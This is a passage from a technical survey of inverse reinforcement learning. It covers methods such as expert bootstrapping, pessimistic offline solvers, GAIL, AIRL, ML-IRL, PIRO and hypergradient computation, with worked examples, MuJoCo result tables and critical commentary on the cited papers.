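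Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the learner can start in any state. Most simulators allow this, but it is often impossible with a real robot. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot learning to do a backflip, which can't be started in mid-air. One option is to train in a simulator, and another is to use the demonstrations inside the inner solve without having to place the robot in a chosen state.

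*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) makes two small changes to Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Soft Actor-Critic trains a critic, which estimates Q-values, and an actor, which is the policy. Both learn from a replay buffer of transitions from the learner's past runs. The first change fills half of each training batch with transitions from the demonstrations, so the critic sees highly rewarded states before the learner can reach them.

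The second change concerns the critic's targets. The critic learns to predict the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and it normally estimates that value from the action the actor would take there. Early in training the actor is poor, so the estimate is too low. In a demonstration, the expert's next action $a_E$ is available too. Wu and Choudhury combine it with the actor's action $\tilde a$:

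$$V(s')=\tau\log\bigl(e^{Q(s',a_E)/\tau}+e^{Q(s',\tilde a)/\tau}\bigr),$$

where $\tau$ is the weight on entropy. This is the value of the best random choice between the two actions for an agent that also earns a reward for randomness. If $\tau=1$, the actor's action is worth 2 and the expert's is worth 5, the estimate is 5.05.

They tested both changes on four walking and running tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The table shows how many iterations each version took to reach 70 per cent of the expert's performance, averaged over five runs.

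| Task | Standard IRL | With expert transitions | With expert actions too | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 | 18 times |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 | 2.1 times |
| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 | 3.4 times |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 | 2.6 times |

Expert transitions alone gave speed-ups of 1.05 to 1.9 times. The 18-fold gain on Hopper is an outlier that came mostly from the better targets. The method has no theoretical guarantee. In one variant tested on Walker2d, which used a different loss for the reward, the second change did not improve the learner's actual return.

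Wu and colleagues point out that expert transitions don't stop the learner from exploring. In the tree, a standard algorithm with the expert's path in its buffer may still try every other path before learning that those paths are worthless. They propose pessimism, giving low Q-values to actions the data don't cover. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings, already does this to avoid overrating untested actions. If no recording in the tree goes right, a pessimistic critic assigns the lowest possible value to going right, and the learner goes left without searching.

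Their method uses an offline algorithm for the inner solve but keeps adding the learner's own runs to the data, so that the learner can learn to recover from mistakes. With four offline algorithms tested on the four MuJoCo tasks, the learner reached a stable 90 per cent of expert performance sooner than Soft Actor-Critic with expert transitions in 14 of the 16 combinations. The two exceptions were both on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, the Soft Actor-Critic baseline took 597 iterations, while the versions with offline algorithms took between 6 and 107. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since the baseline used the same learning rates on every task while the other versions' rates varied.

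In a small maze, one pessimistic version reached 97 per cent of expert performance, while cloning reached 74 per cent and the baseline 21. All these tests were in simulation, although the argument for avoiding resets is about real robots. Wu and colleagues warn that pessimism may be the wrong approach when the learner cannot copy the expert exactly and has to reach the goal another way.

### Competing with the expert instead of the optimum

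Ren and colleagues explain why such shortcuts are safe. Suppose the outer loop picks rewards $f_1,\dots,f_N$ and the inner loop answers with policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$. The true reward $r$ is unknown, but it is one of the candidates, so the average gap between expert and learner under $r$ is no larger than the average gap under the worst fixed reward. The outer loop's choices can fall short of that worst reward by only a small amount on average, called the regret, which shrinks towards zero if it updates the reward by suitable gradient steps. Therefore

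$$J(\pi_E,r)-J(\bar\pi,r)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\bigl[J(\pi_E,f_i)-J(\pi_i,f_i)\bigr]+\text{regret},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a random mixture of the learned policies. The optimal policy for $f_i$ appears nowhere in this bound. It is enough for the inner solve to match the expert on average, and any reinforcement learning algorithm that can do this will work.

They built two algorithms on this result, both using hybrid reinforcement learning, which trains on a mixture of the learner's data and the expert's. HyPE fits a Q-function to the mixture and needs no resets, but its guarantee requires strong assumptions about the Q-functions and the environment. HyPER fits a model of the dynamics to the mixture and improves the policy inside the model, where it can start from any expert state because resetting a model only requires setting its state variables. However, errors in the model add to the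 learner's loss, multiplied by $T^2$ in the bound.

On MuJoCo tasks with random disturbances, both algorithms approached the expert's performance with fewer interactions than standard IRL and FILTER, and they earned more reward than behavioral cloning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the algorithms beat FILTER because they use the expert's actions as well as the states.

In the large maze, a harder test, HyPE earned some reward but did worse than cloning, and beat it only when Ren and colleagues added resets in the environment. HyPER beat cloning without those resets, and reached cloning's level with roughly a tenth of the interactions that HyPE with resets needed. So resets still seem to matter when exploration is hard, but the learner can do them in a model if it can learn an accurate one. Ren and colleagues recommend FILTER if the environment allows resets, HyPER if the dynamics are easy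 to model, and HyPE otherwise.

### Does inverse reinforcement learning need more data than reinforcement learning?

The tree shows how badly one particular procedure can do, but more generally, the amount of data any method needs depends on what it has to recover. Finding one reward that explains the expert is trivial, since a reward of zero everywhere will do. Many theorists therefore try to recover the feasible set, which contains all the rewards that make the expert optimal. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits Metelli and colleagues with the first analysis, in 2021, of how much data this requires. It also describes a later algorithm, US-IRL, that needs only the theoretical minimum amount of data when the learner can sample any state and action at will.

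Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, studied learners without that power. They describe the feasible set with a formula. Choose any value $V(s)$ for each state and any penalty $D(s,a)\ge0$ for each action the expert doesn't take. The expert's actions must have a Q-value of $V(s)$, and the others $V(s)-D(s,a)$. Since a Q-value is the reward plus the expected value of the next state, the reward must be

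$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]-D(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\text{the expert never takes }a\text{ in }s\}.$$

(Values and rewards can also depend on the time step, which the formula leaves out.) To recover the whole set, a learner therefore needs to know which actions the expert takes and where each action leads.

Their online algorithm first explores without any reward, then estimates the transitions and the expert's actions from the data. It also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, so that with high probability no estimated reward is higher than the true one. Ignoring logarithms and lower-order terms, it needs

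$$\frac{T^4|S||A|\log\mathcal N}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $\log\mathcal N$ measures how many different value functions the learner has to cover. Apart from that factor, the rate resembles those for ordinary reinforcement learning. The factor arises because the same estimated transitions must be accurate for every $V$ at once. In the worst case it is about $|S|$, so a problem with 100 states could need about 100 times as many episodes. Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound with the same dependence on states and actions when there are at least as many actions as states.

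If the data consist only of full expert trajectories, about $T^3|S|\log\mathcal N/\epsilon^2$ of them are enough, but the learned rewards are accurate only along the expert's paths. The online result assumes that the learner can see what the expert would do in every state the learner visits, as in DAgger. This provides much more information than a fixed set of demonstrations.

Lazzati and colleagues use only a fixed set and sharpen the comparison with reinforcement learning. They score a reward by how far the expert falls short of optimal under it, the perceptron loss from the previous section. Suppose an expert likes a muffin (+1) slightly more than a cake (+0.99), hates soup (−1), and always eats the muffin. A reward that swaps the values of muffin and cake scores 0.01, and one that gives soup +1 and the others −1 scores 2. The feasible set excludes both, although the first is nearly right.

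To score a candidate reward, CATY-IRL estimates the expert's total reward from the demonstrations and the best possible total from its own exploration. With a finite number of states, scoring one reward takes about $T^3|S||A|/\epsilon^2$ exploration episodes, the same as finding a good policy for one known reward. Scoring every possible reward takes about $|S|$ times as many. Both rates are provably optimal up to logarithmic factors, and exploring well enough to plan for any future reward provably requires the same rate as scoring every reward.

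This suggests that a method with many inner solves could explore thoroughly once, then use the same data to plan for each new reward. The 100 outer steps would still need 100 rounds of planning, but the inner solves would need no further interaction with the environment.

The choice of target matters more in large state spaces. Lazzati and colleagues proved that even in a linear decision process, recovering the feasible set requires expert samples in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can ask about any state. CATY-IRL avoids this requirement by scoring rewards one at a time. It needs about $T^3d/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations and $T^5d^2/\epsilon^2$ exploration episodes, where $d$ is the number of features, and neither depends on the number of states. But Lazzati and colleagues consider the linear assumption too strong for many real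 applications, and they did not test the algorithm experimentally.

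## Can the reward and the policy be learned at the same time?

Planning from scratch after every reward update discards most of the previous solution. Neu and Szepesvári suggested updating the reward and the policy in parallel at different speeds, so that a little planning after each small reward step keeps the policy close to optimal for the current reward, but they did not build such an algorithm.

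Learning the reward and the policy at the same time could work if the reward changes slowly. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and each outer step changes the reward of any state and action by at most $\delta$. The optimal Q-function then moves by at most $10\delta$. If the planner runs one sweep of value iteration after each step, an error of $e$ becomes at most $0.9(e+10\delta)$, and this bound settles at $90\delta$ over repeated steps. With $\delta=0.0001$, the planner stays within 0.01 of the optimal Q-values using one sweep per step, whereas a full solve takes 66.

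The policy must also depend smoothly on the Q-values, as a Boltzmann policy does. Otherwise it could switch abruptly however slowly the Q-values moved.

### Estimating the gradient from sampled paths

The first methods to drop the inner solve used sampling. In maximum entropy IRL, the gradient is the average feature total over all paths minus the expert's. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) estimates that average from a batch of recorded paths. Its model stays as close as possible to a baseline policy's distribution over paths while matching the expert's feature totals to within a tolerance. The model gives path $\zeta$ a probability proportional to its baseline probability times $e^{w\cdot f_\zeta}$, where $f_\zeta$ is the path's feature total.

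If the robot collects paths with some other policy, each path needs a weight to correct for how often that policy produces it:

$$\omega_\zeta=\frac{U(\zeta)}{\pi(\zeta)}\,e^{w\cdot f_\zeta}.$$

Here $U(\zeta)$ and $\pi(\zeta)$ are the products of the action probabilities along the path under the baseline and the sampling policy, respectively. The transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, so the learner doesn't need them. This correction is called importance sampling. The learner can reuse one batch of paths in every outer step, and it produces a linear reward that any planner can use.

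On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, ten demonstrations were enough to recover a reward close to the true one. On a 50-by-50 grid, Boularias and colleagues got a reward similar to the expert's from ten sampled paths. A maximum entropy method that first estimated the transitions from samples missed the reward at the goal and earned about zero. Boularias and colleagues scored the rewards by planning with the exact transitions, so the tests measure the quality of the reward and not how hard it is to use.

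The weakness is the fixed sampling policy, which can miss the most probable paths. The tree with four branches at each of ten steps has about a million paths. If the current reward gives the expert's path 20 and every other path 0, the expert's path has 99.8 per cent of the probability, since $e^{20}$ is about 485 million. A thousand random paths have about one chance in a thousand of including it, and without it the estimated gradient is badly wrong.

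Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, improved the sampler along with the cost. Their cost $c_\theta$ is a neural network, and the loss is

$$J(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i}c_\theta(\zeta_i)+\log\frac1M\sum_{j}\frac{e^{-c_\theta(\zeta_j)}}{q(\zeta_j)},$$

where the first sum covers $N$ demonstrations and the second covers $M$ paths drawn from a distribution $q$. The best choice of $q$ is proportional to $e^{-c_\theta}$, which is the behaviour of a soft agent that minimises the cost. So a better policy is also a better sampler. Each round

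1. runs the current controller and adds its paths to a pool,
2. updates the cost using the pool and the demonstrations,
3. improves the controller for the new cost, with a limit on how far it can move.

The sampled paths come from many controllers, so each path's importance weight uses the average of the controllers' densities. Finn and colleagues also had to add demonstrations to the sampled paths when batches were small. Otherwise the network could keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations without changing the cost of any sampled path, and the loss often fell without limit.

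The method returns both a cost and a controller, and a physical robot used it to learn to place a dish gently in a rack. The cost can be reused in principle, but for complex tasks with few demonstrations, Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the controller rather than reusing the cost, since the learned cost may not be good everywhere.

### Refitting the cost to each policy

Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, gave up on the cost altogether. They search directly for a policy that does at least as well as the expert under every cost in some class. This is the game that Swamy and colleagues later used, with costs in place of rewards. For costs that are linear in the features, with weights of length at most 1, the worst cost for a given policy has a simple formula,

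$$w=\frac{\mu(\pi)-\mu_E}{\lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\rVert}.$$

Refitting the cost is therefore almost free, and the policy takes one gradient step between refits.

We can learn little from these weights about what the expert wants. If the learner takes the motorway, its totals are 6 minutes and 2 euros, compared with the toll-avoiding driver's 8.05 minutes and 0 euros. The formula then gives a cost of 0.70 per euro and −0.72 per minute, so it rewards longer trips, although the driver dislikes spending either time or money. The cost only describes how the learner currently differs from the expert. Once their totals match, the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

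The approach works well for finding policies. On 64-by-64 grids, its policies performed at least 98 per cent as well as those from a linear program that finds the global optimum. On a grid with 65,536 states, training took about 4 minutes, while the linear program took 10 on average. These runs computed exact gradients from known transitions, so they show that the local optima were good but don't test whether trial and error can find them. In a driving simulator with 610 sensor readings, Ho and colleagues learned three human driving styles without a model. The learned policies did not always match the human drivers closely. The "evasive" policy averaged 110 km/h, while the human averaged 150.

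Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extended the idea to costs that can be any function of state and action. The method, known as GAIL, rests on the occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, the discounted number of times a policy visits each state and action. They proved that IRL with a convex penalty $\psi$ on the cost, followed by reinforcement learning, produces the policy that solves

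$$\min_\pi\;\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)-H(\pi),$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$, which here measures the distance between the two occupancy measures. Without a penalty on the cost, the policy matches the expert's occupancy exactly, and the cost is a set of Lagrange multipliers, one for each matching condition. Methods with a full inner solve adjust these multipliers and then recompute the best policy each time.

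Exact matching fails with limited data, because the learner would have to avoid every state and action missing from the recordings. GAIL therefore uses a penalty that turns the comparison into a classification problem. A network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state and action came from the learner, by maximising

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb E_E[\log(1-D(s,a))],$$

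where the first average is over the learner's visits and the second over the expert's. The policy then takes a step to lower $\log D$, which makes the learner harder to tell from the expert, and the discriminator updates again.

The best discriminator is $D=\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$. It equals 0.75 for state-action pairs that the learner visits three times as often as the expert. When the learner matches the expert, it equals 0.5 everywhere, and a planner given that constant cost cannot rank one action above another. Osa and colleagues therefore say that GAIL is not fully an IRL method, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) warns that its learned rewards might not correspond to a true reward.

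Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) changed the discriminator so that a reward would survive. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses

$$D=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)+e^{f(s,s')}},\qquad f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

When $D=0.5$, $f$ equals $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which isn't constant. For a soft agent with deterministic transitions, the log-probability of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current state. Since $f$ has the same form, $g$ can represent the reward and $h$ the value. AIRL returns $g$ for reuse. But AIRL can be hard to train. Zeng and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because it performed poorly even after a lot of tuning.

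### One policy step for each reward step

Zeng and colleagues brought the two-speed idea to the soft likelihood, whose gradient is the expert's discounted total of reward derivatives minus the learner's. Their algorithm, ML-IRL, alternates between one policy improvement and one reward update:

```
choose reward parameters θ and a policy π
repeat K times:
    Q ← soft Q-function of π under the reward r_θ
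    π(a|s) ← proportional to exp Q(s,a)
    τ_E ← one expert trajectory
    τ ← one trajectory from running π
    g ← Σ γ^t ∇r_θ along τ_E  −  Σ γ^t ∇r_θ along τ
    θ ← θ + α·g
```

The third line evaluates the current policy under the current reward, without searching for the optimal policy. The fourth makes better actions more likely. This update never lowers the soft Q-values, and repeating both lines with a fixed reward would converge to the optimal soft policy. The next three lines estimate the gradient from one expert trajectory and one policy trajectory, and the last line updates the reward to raise the likelihood of the demonstrations.

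The gradient estimated from one expert trajectory and one learner trajectory is noisy, but its average is exact. In the two-state example, going Left earns $a$ at once, going Right earns $b$ a step later, and the expert goes Right 80 per cent of the time. At $a=b=0$ the learner goes each way half the time. The expert goes Right and the learner Left 40 per cent of the time, which gives a gradient of $(-1,\,0.9)$. The expert goes Left and the learner Right 10 per cent of the time, which gives $(1,\,-0.9)$. In the remaining half of cases both go the same way and the gradient is zero. The average is $(-0.3,\,0.27)$, which equals the exact gradient.

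The algorithm saves less computation than you might expect from its single loop. In a small tabular problem, evaluating a policy to high accuracy takes about as many sweeps as finding the optimal one by value iteration. The saving comes from approximating the third line too. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues kept the networks from the previous iteration, trained them with Soft Actor-Critic for ten episodes, and then updated the reward once, using five learner trajectories and sampled expert trajectories.

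### Why must the policy move faster than the reward?

The gradient formula requires trajectories from the optimal soft policy for the current reward, but the algorithm samples from a policy that has not yet converged to it. Suppose the weight on tolls is already high enough to make the driver's side street the better choice, but the learner still mostly takes the motorway. The gradient keeps raising the weight, so the reward ends up penalizing tolls too heavily.

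Zeng and colleagues control this with a technique called two-timescale stochastic approximation. If $e_k$ is the largest error in the soft Q-function at iteration $k$, they show that

$$e_k\le\gamma\,e_{k-1}+2L_q\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\rVert,$$

where $L_q$ limits how fast the soft Q-function can change with $\theta$. The policy update shrinks the old error by a fixed factor, and the reward update adds a new error in proportion to its size. The reward must therefore take small steps. For a run of $K$ iterations, they set $\alpha=\alpha_0/K^\sigma$ with $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. A larger $\sigma$ lets the policy follow more closely but slows the reward down.

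Setting $\sigma=\tfrac12$ balances the two, so the average error in the policy's log-probabilities and the average squared length of the likelihood gradient both fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. Bringing both below $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ policy steps and as many reward steps. Because $\varepsilon$ bounds the gradient's squared length, making the gradient itself ten times shorter can take 10,000 times as many steps.

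At a stationary point, the gradient is zero, so no small change in the reward parameters improves the likelihood to first order. With a linear reward, such a point is a global maximum because the likelihood is concave, but with a neural network it may be only a local maximum or a saddle point. In an extreme case, all the hidden units output zero for every input, so the reward is the same everywhere and the gradient is zero whatever the expert did. More than one reward may also reach the global maximum.

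The theorem also assumes that the derivatives of the reward are bounded and change gradually with the parameters. The reward networks in the experiments don't satisfy this assumption because they use rectified linear units, whose slope changes abruptly.

### Imitation and transfer

Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on five MuJoCo tasks with a single expert trajectory, using either a reward that depends on state and action or one that depends only on state. The table shows average total rewards over six runs. Two of the comparison methods also learn rewards. f-IRL fits a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state, and IQ-Learn infers a reward from a learned soft Q-function.

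| Task | Cloning | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state only | ML-IRL, state and action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| HalfCheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,363 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,227 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

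On every task, one of the two versions of ML-IRL scored highest, but its lead over f-IRL was larger than the variation between runs only on Ant. Reporting two versions also gives ML-IRL two chances at the highest score. With ten demonstrations, f-IRL scored higher than ML-IRL on Hopper and Humanoid, and GAIL's score on Ant rose from 1,154 to 4,234. The results show that alternating updates can produce good imitation from one trajectory, but they don't show a clear advantage over f-IRL, whose experiments also used a single loop.

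The transfer test is more relevant to recovering a reward. The expert was a four-legged "ant", and the learner had to control an ant with two disabled legs. In one version, the learner inferred a state-only reward on the normal ant, then used it to train a new policy on the disabled one. In the other, the learner ran the whole method on the disabled ant, using the normal ant's demonstrations.

| Setting | IQ-Learn | AIRL | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state only | True reward |
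|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the learned reward | −1 | 130 | 156 | 188 | 320 |
| Reuse the demonstrations | −12 | −5 | 189 | 222 | 320 |

ML-IRL did best in both settings, but training on its transferred reward achieved only 59 per cent of what training on the true reward did. Reusing the demonstrations to learn a new reward in the new body worked better here, reaching 69 per cent.

### Does the guarantee extend to neural networks?

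Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, point out that the 2022 theory needs accurate soft Q-values, which can't be obtained in practice, so the version with a few Soft Actor-Critic steps has no guarantee. They replace the exact evaluation with one stochastic update to a Q-network, then update the policy and the reward once each. The Q-network and the reward have separate step sizes, chosen so that the policy can keep up with the changing reward.

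The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units, where only the weights into that layer change during training. As $m$ grows, each weight has to move less to change the output, so most units stay on or stay off. The network then behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, as in the earlier theory of linear rewards, with features fixed by the random starting weights. For a fixed policy, the objective becomes concave in the reward parameters up to an error of order $1/\sqrt m$, so any stationary point is close to a global maximum.

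The bound is weak, since it requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^8$ steps, and halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies that number by 256. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a nested version, which makes $k+2$ Q-network updates at outer step $k$. It needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ outer steps, for a total of about $1/\varepsilon^8$ Q-network updates. By these bounds, the single loop needs about as many Q-network updates as the nested version and far more reward updates.

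Zhang and colleagues' final result bounds only the difference in likelihood between the learned and true rewards. Very different rewards can have the same likelihood, so the bound does not support their claim that the algorithm can recover the true reward. The number of demonstrations the result requires also falls with the square of the network's width, so a wide enough network would need only one, which is hard to believe when the expert acts partly at random.

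The experiments are further from the theory than the name suggests. They use networks with two hidden layers of 64 units and train the policy for ten episodes before each reward step, as in the 2022 paper. With one demonstration, the learner scored 5,075 on HalfCheetah and 4,920 on Ant, while the expert scored 5,098 and 5,926. The 2022 paper reported at most 4,473 on HalfCheetah with nearly the same procedure, networks and step sizes. Such a large gap suggests that training length and random seeds can matter as much as the differences between methods.

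### Limiting how far the reward moves

Adversarial training can be unstable because the reward and the policy are each updated in response to the other. Likelihood methods avoid some of this instability, but a reward step that is too large can still lower the likelihood. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) aims to guarantee that no reward step lowers the likelihood.

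Their theory starts with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the optimal soft policy for the current reward. It holds this policy fixed and measures how far the expert's return exceeds the policy's soft return as the reward changes. This surrogate has the same value and gradient as the log-likelihood at the current parameters, but it is too optimistic elsewhere, because a different policy may do better under the new reward. Chen and colleagues prove that

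$$\ell(\theta)\ge\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)-C\,d(\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, $\ell_{\text{old}}$ is the surrogate, and $d(\theta)$ is the largest change in the reward of any state and action. The right-hand side equals the log-likelihood at the current parameters. Maximising it can therefore never lower the likelihood.

The guarantee has almost no practical value, because the penalty for changing the reward always outweighs the gain, so the best choice is always to leave the reward unchanged. If no reward changes by more than $d$, the discounted returns of the expert and the policy can each change by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$, so the surrogate can rise by at most $2d/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty's constant $C$ is larger than $2|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With a discount of 0.9, four actions and rewards of at most 1, the gain is at most $20d$ and the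 penalty is about $281{,}000d$. Chen and colleagues say only that $C$ is often so large that the updates become too small.

The guarantee also requires solving the inner problem exactly before every reward step. Under that condition, ordinary gradient ascent can already ensure that the likelihood never falls, provided its steps are small enough. This follows from a standard result, because Zeng and colleagues proved that the likelihood gradient changes at a limited rate.

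The practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), is more useful than the theorem. It replaces $C$ with an adjustable penalty coefficient $\mu$ and measures the change in reward over sampled states and actions. PIRO raises $\mu$ if the reward changes much more than a chosen target and lowers it if the reward changes much less. Each iteration trains the policy with several rounds of Soft Actor-Critic, then takes several reward steps under this penalty.

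Chen and colleagues compared PIRO with twelve other methods, averaging over five runs. They used one demonstration per task, except for the robot hand task, where they used ten.

| Task | ML-IRL | Best other baseline | PIRO | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,383 | 3,590 | 5,967 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 5,573 | 1,848 | 5,955 | 5,501 |
| Walker2d | 4,795 | 4,158 | 5,644 | 5,525 |
| Hopper | 3,316 | 3,536 | 3,362 | 3,633 |
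| HalfCheetah | 11,873 | 9,645 | 12,587 | 12,266 |
| Small ant maze | 4.2 | 11.9 | 25.7 | 35.6 |
| Medium ant maze | 0.9 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 26.9 |
| Large ant maze | 0.3 | 3.4 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | −251 | 44 | 254 | 1,063 |

PIRO scored highest on every task except Hopper. It scored nearly six times as much as the best baseline on the robot hand, its largest relative gain, and two to three times as much in the mazes. Each iteration took 96 to 178 seconds, compared with 93 to 166 for ML-IRL and 3 to 14 for GAIL. PIRO's training curves were steadier than those of most baselines, though they still fluctuated in the mazes.

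Some of the baselines look weak. f-IRL scored 980 on Ant in Chen and colleagues' tests but 4,572 in Zeng and colleagues' tests, with the same expert score. Chen and colleagues standardised batch sizes and training lengths, which may have hurt some methods. The comparison with ML-IRL is more informative, because ML-IRL did well on the walking tasks and PIRO still beat it on all five. But PIRO also takes more reward steps per round, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from limiting the change in reward.

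PIRO learns an explicit reward that can be reused. When Chen and colleagues added wind to a lunar landing simulator, a policy trained on this reward still landed in most of the examples they show, but they don't report a success rate.

### What do alternating updates give up?

Alternating does not worsen the order of the 2022 bound, because sampling noise means that gradient ascent with one trajectory each from the expert and the learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps even when every inner solve is exact. Its disadvantage is that the reward steps are smaller. In the calculation with one sweep per reward step, a reward that has to change by 1 in total needs at least 10,000 steps of 0.0001, and so at least 10,000 sweeps. A learner that solves each problem fully could make the same change in ten steps of 0.1, using 660 sweeps. Larger steps early on would narrow the gap, but alternating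 can easily be slower on a problem small enough to solve exactly.

Alternating updates also make the final policy weaker evidence about the final reward. After a full inner solve, the policy shows what the current reward leads to. With alternating updates, the policy has been trained on a long series of rewards, and training from scratch on the last one may not produce a good policy. GAIL is the extreme case, since its policy can match the expert while its final cost is constant. Checking the reward from an alternating method requires training a new policy on it, which brings back one full solve at the end.

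Exploration is a further problem. The tracking argument assumes that the learner knows the Q-values of all actions, including ones it has never tried. When it has to discover them, a small change in the reward can require behaviour very different from anything the current policy does, and the learner may not find it in a few more episodes of training. Results from the ant mazes, where exploration is hard, fit this explanation. In the PIRO comparison, ML-IRL came close to or outperformed the expert on the walking tasks, but it scored 0.3 in the large maze, where the expert scored 11.5. The comparison did not include a full inner solve, so the mazes may simply have been too hard for the reinforcement learning algorithm.

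## Can one differentiate through the inner solution itself?

In the alternating methods, the policy always lags slightly behind the reward. One can instead solve the inner problem and then calculate how its solution would shift if the reward changed. Policy matching does this for a table of Q-values, using a fixed-point equation for the derivative of $Q^*$. Implicit differentiation generalizes this and also works when the policy has its own parameters, such as neural network weights.

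### Deriving the hypergradient

Let $\eta$ be the policy parameters and $\theta$ the reward parameters. The inner solve minimises a loss $L_{\text{in}}(\eta,\theta)$, which for a soft agent is minus its expected reward and entropy bonus. The outer loss $L_{\text{out}}(\eta)$ measures how badly the policy fits the demonstrations. At the inner solution $\eta^*(\theta)$, the slope of the inner loss is zero:

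$$\nabla_\eta L_{\text{in}}(\eta^*(\theta),\theta)=0.$$

This is true for every $\theta$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\theta$ is also zero. Since $\theta$ appears both directly and through $\eta^*$, the chain rule gives

$$H\,\frac{d\eta^*}{d\theta}+B=0,\qquad H=\nabla^2_{\eta\eta}L_{\text{in}},\quad B=\nabla^2_{\eta\theta}L_{\text{in}}.$$

The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes the curvature of the inner loss, and $B$ describes how each reward parameter changes its slope. If $H$ has an inverse, the sensitivity of the policy to the reward is $-H^{-1}B$. Another use of the chain rule gives the hypergradient, the gradient of the outer loss through the inner solution:

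$$\frac{dL_{\text{out}}}{d\theta}=-B^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\eta L_{\text{out}}.$$

In the two-state example, going Left earns $a$ immediately, going Right earns $b$ one step later, and the expert goes Right 80% of the time. The learner goes Right with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. With an entropy weight of 1, the slope of the inner loss is $p(1-p)(\eta-g)$, where $g=0.9b-a$. At $a=b=0$ the solution is $\eta=0$, which gives $p=0.5$, $H=0.25$ and $B=(0.25,-0.225)$, so the sensitivity is $(-1,\,0.9)$. If the outer loss is the negative log-likelihood, its slope is $p-0.8=-0.3$, and the hypergradient is $(0.3,-0.27)$.

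### The cost of the inverse Hessian

A policy network with 10,000 weights has a Hessian with 100 million entries, and factorising it takes about 330 billion multiplications. Computing the hypergradient requires only the vector $v$ that solves $Hv=\nabla_\eta L_{\text{out}}$, but even finding this vector takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) describes this inverse-Hessian-vector product as the main bottleneck.

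Iterative methods need only products of $H$ with a vector, which a program can compute without storing $H$. One of them, the Neumann series, adds up terms of the form

$$H^{-1}g=c\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(I-cH)^i g,$$

where $g$ is now the outer gradient and $c$ is a small enough step size. With $c=1$ and a curvature of 0.25, ten terms give 94 per cent of the answer. With a curvature of 0.01, they give less than 10 per cent. *Efficient Curvature-Aware Hypergradient Approximation for Bilevel Optimization* (2025) combines this calculation with the inner solve, using approximate Newton steps for both.

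Unrolling avoids the Hessian by differentiating through every iteration of the inner solver. This requires storing the intermediate results, so memory use grows with the number of iterations. Stopping the solver early saves memory but makes the gradient less accurate.

A third approach estimates second derivatives by random perturbation. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) shift all the parameters at once by random amounts, then by the opposite amounts, and compare the two gradients. The computation then grows in proportion to the length of a trajectory instead of its square. Their inner problem is maximum-likelihood IRL, and their outer problem is choosing how the learner should behave while interacting with the expert.

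The formula also assumes that the inner solve has finished, but it rarely has when the policy is a neural network. In the two-state example, suppose the reward gap $g$ is 3, so the best policy goes Right 95 per cent of the time, but the learner so far does so only 27 per cent of the time. The curvature there is −0.17, whereas it is positive at any inner solution, so dividing by it reverses the sign of the step.

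### Replacing second derivatives with a second policy

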